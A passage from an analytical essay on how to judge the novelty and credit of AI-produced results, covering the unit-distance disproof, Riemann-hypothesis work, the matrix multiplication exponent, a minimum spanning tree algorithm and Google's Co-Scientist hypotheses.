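The result contradicted a belief Erdős had held for decades. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, and according to Noga Alon, it would be fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Most of that effort probably went into trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. By contrast, a large majority of the model's recorded reasoning was about constructing a counterexample, according to Arul Shankar,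 who read it.

At least one specialist, Jacob Tsimerman, had started on the same approach. He briefly looked for a counterexample in number fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he describes that as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin explains that the approach looked unpromising because, in any fixed field, the natural generalisation of the grid gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that a different field would help. This is the best evidence that the idea was original, because anyone who tested the simpler version would have had reason to stop.

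Thomas Bloom thinks people missed the construction because finding it required a mathematician who would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove it, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory, the branch of algebra that supplies the sequences of fields. If one mathematician in ten met each of these four conditions (an invented figure), and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. At that rate, a proof of a few pages could go undiscovered for a long time.

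Melanie Matchett Wood goes further. She believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if they had spent about as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof, though she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group without that proof. If she is right, people could have found the result, even though it was beyond the written record. Tsimerman's experience is some evidence against her, and he warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Being told to look for a counterexample would also give her imagined group valuable information.

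Gowers proposes measuring the value of such information by treating a proof's difficulty as roughly the length of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, an expert without them could try all 2^k possible series, so ten bits would mean 1,024 attempts. A surprising hint should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" is worth one bit if experts think the conjecture is as likely to be false as true. If they give it only a 5% chance of being false, the hint is worth log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits.

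For the unit-distance proof, Gowers suggests a few hints of this kind, such as generalising the known construction and, on Sawin's advice, using fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. He suspects these hints are fairly short in total. He thinks an expert would have needed a much longer series to reach Larry Guth and Nets Katz's near-complete solution of Erdős's problem about how few different distances n points can have, because that proof brought several surprising tools into the subject. He says these are guesses, and nobody has measured either series.

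Gowers still said he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, and Shankar concluded that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was more reserved about what mathematicians can learn from it. In his view, it shows that number theory is more relevant to such problems than people suspected, but it doesn't supply the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

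It is less clear how widely the method applies. Sawin tried to extend it to the problem about different distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, and met serious obstacles in both. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) is an unfinished attempt to lower the 4/3 limit, published because the disproof had revived interest in the problem. In July, a post on a theory blog, *Would Erdos have been happy with the resolution* (Computational Complexity, 2026), noted that people had recently disproved another of Erdos's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture, which holds that any set of numbers has either nearly as many different sums or nearly as many different products as its size allows. The timing suggests that the unit-distance proof may have led to this second disproof, but doesn't establish it.

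### A zero-free strip for the zeta function

In October 2026 OpenAI released a more important result that drew on more readily available ideas. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for prime numbers have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all at exactly 1/2. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros in even a thin strip of fixed width next to 1. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8 or, by a symmetry of the function, below 1/8. The number of primes up to x therefore differs from a standard estimate by at most about x^(7/8), compared with about x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis.

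The proof works in the number field that contains √−3. This field has its own zeta function, which factorises:

ζ_F(s) = ζ(s) × L(s).

Here ζ is the ordinary zeta function and L is a related function that is finite everywhere. If ζ were zero at a point to the right of 7/8, other than s = 1, their product, the field's function, would also be zero there. So a proof that the field's function has no zeros in that region shows that ζ has none there either. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out a general form of this step, which gives the same bound for a large family of related functions.

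The field also contains the cube roots of 1, which appear in the proof's main ingredient, cubic Gauss sums. These are sums of complex numbers that encode which remainders are perfect cubes after division by a prime. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof draws on techniques that Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed. It needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected such a proof to require them. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

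Even so, experts considered it a great advance. Radziwiłł said most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result. Alex Kontorovich said the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

The distance criterion would underrate this result, because all its ingredients came from number theory. But that also makes the model's success harder to explain by breadth of knowledge alone. Few discrete geometers know class field theory, whereas Dunn and Radziwiłł knew their own techniques better than anyone. Nobody had noticed that the existing methods could together exclude zeros from a whole strip.

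Other researchers built on the proof almost at once. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, replaced cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones. The resulting argument is shorter and more readable, but it excludes zeros only above 599/600, a strip 75 times narrower than the original proof's. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the method to other fields and cites five related works from October alone. One of them came from the AI company Axiom, so the follow-up was fast partly because AI systems can now produce papers quickly.

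Some of this work soon became obsolete. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used the 7/8 result to lower the upper limit on the constant from 0.2 to about 0.14. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to this constant being at most zero, so the proof of the hypothesis in November superseded the new limit within weeks. Cook (2026) writes in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* that attention has since moved to a more general conjecture, which the work on other number fields may still help with. Counting the follow-up papers in October would not have shown how soon most of them would become obsolete.

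### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this for blocks within blocks, a matrix of size n = 2^k takes

7^k = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81

multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

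By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known value to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) reported that computer scientist François Le Gall called the numerical improvements since 1987 "small" and extremely difficult to obtain.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI's results settled the question in two steps. A preprint of 2 October reached 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. A second preprint, of 24 November, proved that no method can do better and that the exponent is the same in every number system of the relevant kind, with a Lean proof of the exponent. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 corresponds to 1 billion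 operations, the 2024 record to about 3 billion, and the expected exponent of 2 to 100 million.

A model that only repeated expert opinion would have answered 2. The outcome of the unit-distance conjecture was also unexpected, but a solver there had only two answers to choose from. Here the possible exponents ran from 2 to 2.371, so a lucky guess is even less plausible. By November, though, the answer was less surprising than it would have been in the summer. People had re-proved the October bound in several ways, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had shown that this kind of argument could not go below 9/4. That made 9/4 a natural candidate, although it didn't rule out a better method of another kind.

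The two halves also differ in how new their methods look. The October bound came from applying Strassen's existing theory to polynomial multiplication, which makes it a recombination much like the unit-distance proof. People understood it quickly, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had explained it by the end of the month.

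The November proof has no such obvious precedent. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least some constant multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², which leaves the lower bound on the exponent at 2. The new proof supposes that some method has an exponent below 9/4. Applying that method repeatedly would compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows. To compress them, the proof assigns each tensor, a many-way array of numbers, a value that behaves like a distance. In matrix multiplication the three shared indices form a triangle, and 9/4 comes from joining its corners to a centre by three equal arms.

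### The objection that it is all recombination

Critics can accept that these results are correct and new but still deny that models do more than combine existing ideas. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca argues that every technique in the unit-distance proof already existed and that the model's only original contribution was combining them. vzocca adds that refuting the conjecture doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows the true growth rate.

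The usual reply is that most human mathematics is recombination too. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* accepts that the model worked with known ideas, but says that a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity". Alon and colleagues cite similar work by people. Hendrik Lenstra built error-correcting codes from infinite sequences of number fields, and Akshay Venkatesh used sequences of number fields to pack spheres densely. Both applied known number theory to another subject, and it would be odd to call that original only when a person does it.

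This reply supports the value of the results, but it doesn't settle what models can do. People also occasionally introduce a concept with no clear precedent, and a model might be excellent at combining ideas without ever introducing one. Gowers raised a similar possibility in May, that models had an advantage only in certain styles of problem, such as finding an unexpected counterexample, where wide knowledge and patience matter most. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed. The October release supports his bet, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among its 372 results, or 21%. But a general proof can also recombine existing ideas, as the 7/8 result did.

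The objection also needs a limit, because in a literal sense every theorem recombines axioms. One possible limit, based on Gowers's hints, is to call a result a recombination only if experts who know the ingredients could rebuild it from a few short hints. A result would count against the critics if its decisive idea had no precedent in any field and experts needed a long series of hints to find it.

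The unit-distance proof doesn't meet this standard, because its ingredients were known and Gowers thinks the hints are short. The 7/8 result doesn't meet it either, because it needed no new concept. The lower bound for matrix multiplication is a stronger candidate, because it seems to introduce new objects and it crossed a barrier that earlier methods had barely approached. But the proof is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers, and by the end of November specialists had not yet judged whether the idea of a price for tensors has a precedent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another candidate, but it is so long that people will need much more time to identify its main ideas.

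So a result that separates the two positions may already exist, but nobody has shown that either of these results does. Specialists could check by searching for earlier uses of the main ideas. They could also give hints, one at a time, to colleagues who haven't read the proof until someone can reconstruct it.

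## Separating the model's part from the human's

A result is evidence about the model only to the extent that the model produced it. A proof can be correct, new and original even though a person supplied the key idea. People also choose the problem, suggest where to look, and pick out the model's one good suggestion from among fifty bad ones.

### The parts of a discovery

A mathematical discovery has at least six parts that could come from a person or a model:

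- Choosing the problem. This counts for little with a famous problem, but it can be most of the achievement if nobody had thought to ask the question.
- Choosing the approach, such as whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and which simpler case to start from.
- The decisive idea, after which an expert could finish the proof without another surprise.
- The detailed argument.
- Checking the argument and searching for earlier solutions.
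- Writing the result up, in prose or in Lean.

Selection is a human contribution that is easy to overlook. Someone who picks the right idea out of 1,000 a model proposed helps choose the approach, even if they write no mathematics. By Gowers's measure, that choice counts as log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

### Three grades and the records that support them

| Grade | What the model supplied | What supports the grade |
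|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Searches, calculations, wording or small improvements, while people supplied the approach and the main idea | A statement of what the authors used the model for |
| Jointly developed | At least one essential step, within a plan that people helped to shape | Dated prompts and logs that show who first proposed each step |
| AI-discovered | The approach and the decisive idea, while people at most posed the problem, checked the answer and tidied it up | All the prompts, a count of the attempts, and a rerun from the bare problem |

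The model's contribution can vary between results in the same paper. *Tight Bounds for (1+ε)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (2026) has a section on its use of AI for each theorem. ChatGPT helped remove some unnecessary factors from a running-time estimate for the first theorem and helped develop the proofs of the other two. The first theorem would therefore count as AI-assisted, and the other two probably as jointly developed.

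A general statement about who contributed what is less informative than the conversation itself, even when the human claims little credit. OpenAI's October release included a proof that certain functions related to the zeta function have no Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1. Ben Green of Oxford found a more elegant version by talking it through with OpenAI's Astra model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Green as saying that "no human originality is claimed". But a leading number theorist's questions can guide a model substantially, and only the conversation would show how much Green's did.

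Anthropic's August 2026 result on the zeros of the zeta function comes closer to the top grade. In a first session, Claude proposed 650 ideas that all failed. According to Anthropic, encouragement seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. After finding the result, Claude had other copies of itself look for counterexamples and prove it again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check that it was new. It then offered to write the paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A record should include the encouragement, even though it contains no mathematics, because Claude might have given up without it.

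The best way to measure how much a hint helped is to rerun the model without it, but one rerun is not enough. Even if the model fails 20 times without the hint, its success rate could be as high as 14%, since at that rate it would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the most famous result whose credit is hard to divide. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

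ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime number p, so the function carries information about the primes. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the hypothesis is that all of these have real part 1/2.

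The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that count is off by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that, as we count primes up to larger numbers, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count to, which for a trillion is 1 million. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis being true (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

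### The solved analogue and Stepanov's method

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. In this setting, called function fields, the polynomials' coefficients are remainders after division by a prime p, and the hypothesis becomes a statement about how many solutions an equation has.

For the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 with p = 5, only remainders on division by 5 matter. When x = 0, the right side is 1, which is the square of both 1 and 4, so there are two solutions. Trying all five values of x gives eight solutions in total. Under the hypothesis, the number of solutions to an equation of this kind differs from p by at most 2√p. Here the difference is 3, and 2√5 is about 4.5. André Weil proved the general statement around 1940 with deep methods from algebraic geometry. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof for a large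 family of these equations.

Stepanov's method counts the N values of x for which the right side is a nonzero square. It relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, even if repeated roots count several times. For example, (x − 2)³ has degree 3 and one root, which counts three times. If a polynomial of degree D has each of the N values as a root repeated m times, then mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

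The difficulty is to get many repetitions from a polynomial of low degree. Apart from constant factors in the last two terms, Stepanov's polynomial has a degree of about mp/2 + m² + p. Dividing by m gives

N ≤ p/2 + m + p/m.

About half of all values should be squares, so m + p/m is the error. For p = 1,000,000, the error is 100,010 when m is either 10 or 100,000. The smallest error is 2,000, at m = √p = 1,000. The same argument limits the number of non-squares, and together the two limits keep N close to p/2.

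Stepanov's method relies on calculus to test whether a root repeats, because a polynomial and its derivative are both zero at a repeated root. A whole number has no derivative, so nobody had an obvious way to adapt it to the ordinary primes.

### Alpöge's account

Alpöge's announcement was a four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Its timeline starts on 6 October, with an OpenAI result the note calls the Stepanov determinant, and ends on 16 November, with a proof of a more general hypothesis. The OpenAI result was probably the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, because one simplified version of it carries Stepanov's name. If so, the work on the Riemann hypothesis began with an idea from a rival company's model.

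Alpöge writes that he directed the work towards combining two quite different ideas, both present in a toy setting (a simplified case for trying out a method). One of the ideas was already "new and shocking". He then guided Claude to the right analogous situation, and from there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

In the one example he gives of Claude's contribution, Claude suggested how many theta lifts to chain together. A theta lift is a standard way of turning one automorphic form, a highly symmetrical function, into another with a different group of symmetries. Ideas from the toy setting had led the two of them to look at chains of these lifts, in which each lift was meant to play the role of a repeated root. The chain had to control a sum over the primes and their powers up to some limit X, in which each power of a prime p counts as log p. For X = 10, the terms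 are three times log 2 (for 2, 4 and 8), twice log 3 (for 3 and 9), log 5 and log 7, which add up to about 7.8. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this sum differs from X by not much more than √X. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts.

Alpöge expects this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but then asks what else the length could have been. The analogy with Stepanov's argument suggests this length, since √p repetitions was the best choice there too. Early readings of the Lean code describe a similar trade-off, in which the gain grows in proportion to the number of lifts and the cost grows with its square, so the two balance at about √X. The harder step may have been believing that anyone could control a chain that gets longer as X grows.

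Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a chain at all. But in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", and only the chain's length is Claude's own suggestion. Even with the author's account, readers can disagree about who had the decisive idea.

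### The checks and the missing explanation

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean. Maier reports that it contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the proof establishes exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several separately written programs then checked the logic, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further check at the University of Waterloo, in which one of these programs accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

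On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines that passed the same kinds of check. That is less than half a percent of the original's 17 million lines, so the original's length is a poor measure of how much mathematics the proof needed.

Explaining the proof has been much harder. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a version in ordinary language that ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable "slop" and did not publish. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still assumes 13 statements without proving them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

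The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so the Lean code isn't one. Their definition is reasonable and points to a part of the work that people may value most, but it doesn't change what Claude and Alpöge achieved. Before November nobody could establish that the hypothesis was true, and now anyone with enough computing power can confirm that it follows from Lean's axioms.

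### How much of the proof was Claude's

Claude almost certainly produced most of the detailed argument and the Lean code. According to Maier, Alpöge writes that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, and nobody can write out a proof they don't understand. The timeline also supports this, since writing 17 million lines between 6 October and 16 November would require more than 400,000 lines a day.

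There is much less evidence about the approach and the decisive idea, because Alpöge's note is the only account of who proposed what. He works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before the announcement and benefits when Claude gets the credit. But he rejects the cynical reading of that timing, and mathematicians usually have a strong reason to claim ideas for themselves, which makes his crediting Claude more believable. His example about √X is a poor guide to the rest, because he chose it as the most striking of "tens" of such moments.

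On this account, Alpöge and Claude developed the proof together. Alpöge brought in the toy setting and found the right analogous case, which may have been very valuable contributions. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao said in March the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If combining the two ideas was that connection, a person supplied an important part of it, but if the hard part was making the chain of lifts work, Claude supplied more. Specialists can't settle this until they understand the proof well enough to say which steps were hard.

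The logs could also show whether Alpöge thought of the analogous case himself or picked it from a list Claude had written, how many other directions the two abandoned, and how often he corrected Claude after it began to outpace him. Anthropic could also rerun the model from before the proof with different amounts of help. One group of runs would get only the statement of the hypothesis, another would also get the October result, and a third would get Alpöge's choice of setting as well. If only the third group made progress, his guidance was essential. If all three did, the proof would deserve the top grade whatever he had contributed the first time.

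In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) takes Alpöge's word "discovered" to mean that he wasn't claiming intellectual credit in the traditional sense. Persiflage compares him to someone who finds a book containing the proof and takes it off the shelf. After a reader criticised the comparison, Persiflage agreed that it made Alpöge seem too passive and admitted not knowing how to judge his achievement.

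### The minimum spanning tree algorithm

Credit for another result from November 2026 is easier to assign. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose roads between four towns would cost 1 (A to B), 2 (B to C), 3 (A to C), 4 (C to D) and 5 (B to D). A simple method is to go through the roads from cheapest to most expensive and build each one unless it would close a loop. This means building AB and BC, skipping AC, and building CD, for a total cost of 7.

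Doubling the number of roads more than doubles the time it takes to sort them by cost. Computer scientists wanted a method that runs in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the number of roads. In the 1990s Karger, Klein and Tarjan found one that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found a method without randomness that exceeds linear time only by a factor that grows so slowly that it would never exceed 4 on any network anyone could build.

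Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the final step on 23 November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying its work.

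The result adds more to what is known about the problem than to the speed of solving it. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published a method that is as fast as any method based on comparing costs, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, the 2002 method must have run in linear time all along.

The authors say an AI discovered this result. Their statement is good evidence because they gave up credit they could have claimed and because they worked through the argument. Someone who has simplified a proof knows its main ideas and can say where they came from, which Alpöge cannot yet do for most of his. The word "minimal" still leaves some doubt, because a suggestion to revisit a particular older algorithm might take one line of a prompt and save the model most of the search. The authors also reworked what the model first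 wrote, so the published text doesn't show how much was wrong or missing.

### Whether a large search is brute force

A sceptic could accept that the ideas came from the model but object that a company can find a proof by running thousands of agents until one succeeds. On this view, the computing budget explains the success, just as a thief can open a safe by trying every combination.

Blind search can't explain a long proof. Suppose that each line of the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof offered a choice of only two possibilities. The number of possible texts would be

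2^76,000 ≈ 10^22,878.

A billion computers, each testing a billion texts a second since the Big Bang, would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ texts by now. Many different texts prove the same theorem, but such proofs would have to be implausibly common for this search to find one.

Search can explain much more if a checker can test the parts separately. If each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the original release took 1,000 tries, and Lean could confirm each one before the model moved on, the whole proof would take 819 million tries. That would require a lot of computation, but it is possible, so the objection has some merit for the detailed argument.

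But this assumes that the agents already know which lemmas to prove. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will be useful. If a plan for a proof involves 20 choices with ten options each, and nobody can tell whether it works until it is complete, there are 10²⁰ plans, too many to try. The agents need to judge which unfinished plans are promising, and that is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight. In the Riemann proof, some of that judgement came from Alpöge, so the search doesn't explain the choice of plan, and his note doesn't fully show how he and the model divided the work of choosing it.

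The size of the search also varies widely between results. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for Navier–Stokes, but Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in the October release took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, which rules out a search on that scale. If exploring one idea takes 10,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough for 2,000 ideas. That may be more than a mathematician considers in a year, but it is far fewer than 10²⁰. Claude's result of August 2026 took about 31 million output tokens over two sessions.

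To help separate luck from judgement, testers could fix the problems and the number of tokens in advance, then compare two ways of using that many tokens. In one, the model starts afresh 1,000 times. In the other, it makes one long attempt and can learn from what has failed. If the fresh starts solve 5% of the problems and the long attempt solves 40%, most of the long attempt's successes depend on the model using its failures to decide what to try next. If both solve 5%, repeated chances are enough to explain the successes.

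Success on a small budget would show that the model doesn't need a huge search for problems of that kind. GPT-6 Astra has already done this on a small scale, solving Erdős problems 74 and 126 within a limit of $300 each. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a problem may need a long investigation even if the solver has good judgement. Human work on the Riemann hypothesis was also a long search, which took 167 years and involved thousands of people, most of whom failed.

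As a sceptic could point out, brute force took place during training, when the developer spent far more on computing than any of these tests would allow. No limit on the test can exclude this. But if the developer trained the model before anyone had solved the problem, training could not have been a search for that proof unless the problem was among the training tasks. Otherwise, training gives the model a general skill at choosing what to try, and the test would measure that skill.

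## Judging novelty where an experiment must decide

A computer can check a proof that a model writes in Lean, but when a model suggests that a certain drug slows a certain cancer, someone has to grow the cells and treat them to find out whether it is right. Agents have made hypotheses plentiful and easy to produce, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), but testing them is still slow and costly.

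A laboratory therefore can't try everything and keep what works, as a search with a verifier can. Suppose an agent writes 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, and the laboratory can test only five. Five picked at random will include at least one true hypothesis only 42% of the time, so much of the achievement lies in choosing which five to test.

Checking whether the idea is new is also harder. An Erdős problem has an exact statement to search for, but a hypothesis about a drug may be new only in the drug, the target or the disease, and papers on any of these may already contain most of the hypothesis. Some ideas look new only because the laboratories that tried them found nothing and never published.

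To avoid waiting for an experiment, researchers can ask a model about one that is finished but unpublished, as with the unpublished physics problems. Researchers at Imperial College London did this with Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses.

### How the islands spread between species

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It typically has a protein shell, called the head, that contains its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A tail usually fits only one species or strain, so it largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect.

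Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are a large family of DNA stretches in bacterial chromosomes that spread by exploiting phages. Most of these islands travel in heads built from a phage's proteins. Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, described a group that make their own heads and need only a phage's tail.

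Nearly identical islands of this group turn up in different species of bacteria, and one appears in seven. This was puzzling because an island that takes its tail from a phage of its own host should mostly spread within that host's species.

*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the Imperial team's answer. The team activated an island in the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The phage that activates this island has short tails, while the island's heads need long ones, so the bacteria released tailless heads containing the island's DNA. The island did not reach any other species this way.

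The team then mixed these heads with tails from phages that infect another species, *E. coli*. They had disabled those phages' gene for making heads to get the tails alone. The heads and tails joined outside the cell, and the resulting particles could inject the island's DNA into different species, depending on the tail.

### What Co-Scientist received and proposed

The team had not published this result because a patent was pending, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that they chose a question they had already answered because testing the system's answer to a new one could have taken years. Co-Scientist received the research question, an introduction to the subject and a list of references that included the 2023 paper.

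Within two days the system returned five ranked hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked one matched the team's finding that the islands take tails from diverse phages and so reach more hosts. José Penadés, who led the laboratory work with Tiago Costa, wondered whether someone had broken into his computer. He asked Google, which said it had not seen his data. That is the company's own assurance, but the material he had given the system is enough to explain the answer without a leak.

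Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses by tournament. Some of its agents write hypotheses, others criticise or improve them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs through a simulated scientific debate. Each hypothesis gains or loses points on the Elo scale that chess players use. On the standard scale, a lead of d points means an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The rating measures which hypothesis the ranking agent prefers, and a persuasive false one can come first.

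*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (*Nature*, May 2026) includes a small test of whether experts agree with such rankings. For each of 11 research questions, specialists ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but at 2.36 it was only slightly better than 2.5, the average of the four ranks.

### The objection from the 2023 paper

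Critics objected that the team's earlier paper, whose title says that the islands steal tails "to spread in nature", had already given most of the answer. Alqurainy and colleagues had also reported related islands in many genera, suggested that an exceptionally broad range of hosts might explain this, and mentioned that phages might make more tails than they need. A reader who also knew that tails determine the host needed only to suppose that the islands use tails from phages of different species.

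The paper does not include that step. At the time, the researchers thought the islands could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not rely on that assumption. The published summary of its top hypothesis omits the more surprising part of the laboratory finding, that heads leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside.

Penadés largely accepts the objection. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said in an article reproduced by Fanatical Futurist (2025), and the system put the bits together. But he replied that other AI systems had failed to do this, some even when the team gave them the paper containing the answer. According to a forum discussion, *Sparks of original thought*, he also said that the other four hypotheses all made sense. He said his team had never considered one of them and was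 now working on it.

The failures of other systems show that models of that time didn't automatically make this step. But a system that can't find an answer in a paper that contains it is a weak baseline. The untested hypothesis could become better evidence than the matching one because nobody knew the answer, but only if experiments support it.

Press accounts often contrast Co-Scientist's two days with the team's decade. That comparison is unfair to the team, because much of their time went into experiments that Co-Scientist didn't have to do, and they also had to discover the islands that the question was about. He and colleagues write that they ran the experiments because they suspected the islands might use other phages' tails. Researchers often tidy up the order of events in papers, but if this account is right, the team had the idea well before proving it.

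The strength of the remaining evidence depends on the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system able to join published facts would rank the right answer first half the time, and that a system limited to recall would do so 1% of the time, through a leak. The likelihood ratio would be 50, which is strong evidence that Co-Scientist can go beyond recall. Suppose also that a system able to see what specialists would miss would succeed half the time, and that one that reasons like a well-read specialist would succeed 40% of the time. That ratio would be only 1.25, which is weak evidence that Co-Scientist can see what specialists would miss. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing quoted by Horizons, was unsurprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

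### Rating ideas before and after the work

A single striking case may be unrepresentative, so researchers have also compared large numbers of ideas. In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers judged human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, by a statistically significant margin, and slightly less feasible.

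The AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates, and picked the best by having a model compare them in a tournament. This selection favours ideas that look good on paper, which may not be the ones that work.

The team tested that in a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They assigned ideas at random to 43 experts, who carried them out as research projects, and other researchers reviewed the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in score:

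| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

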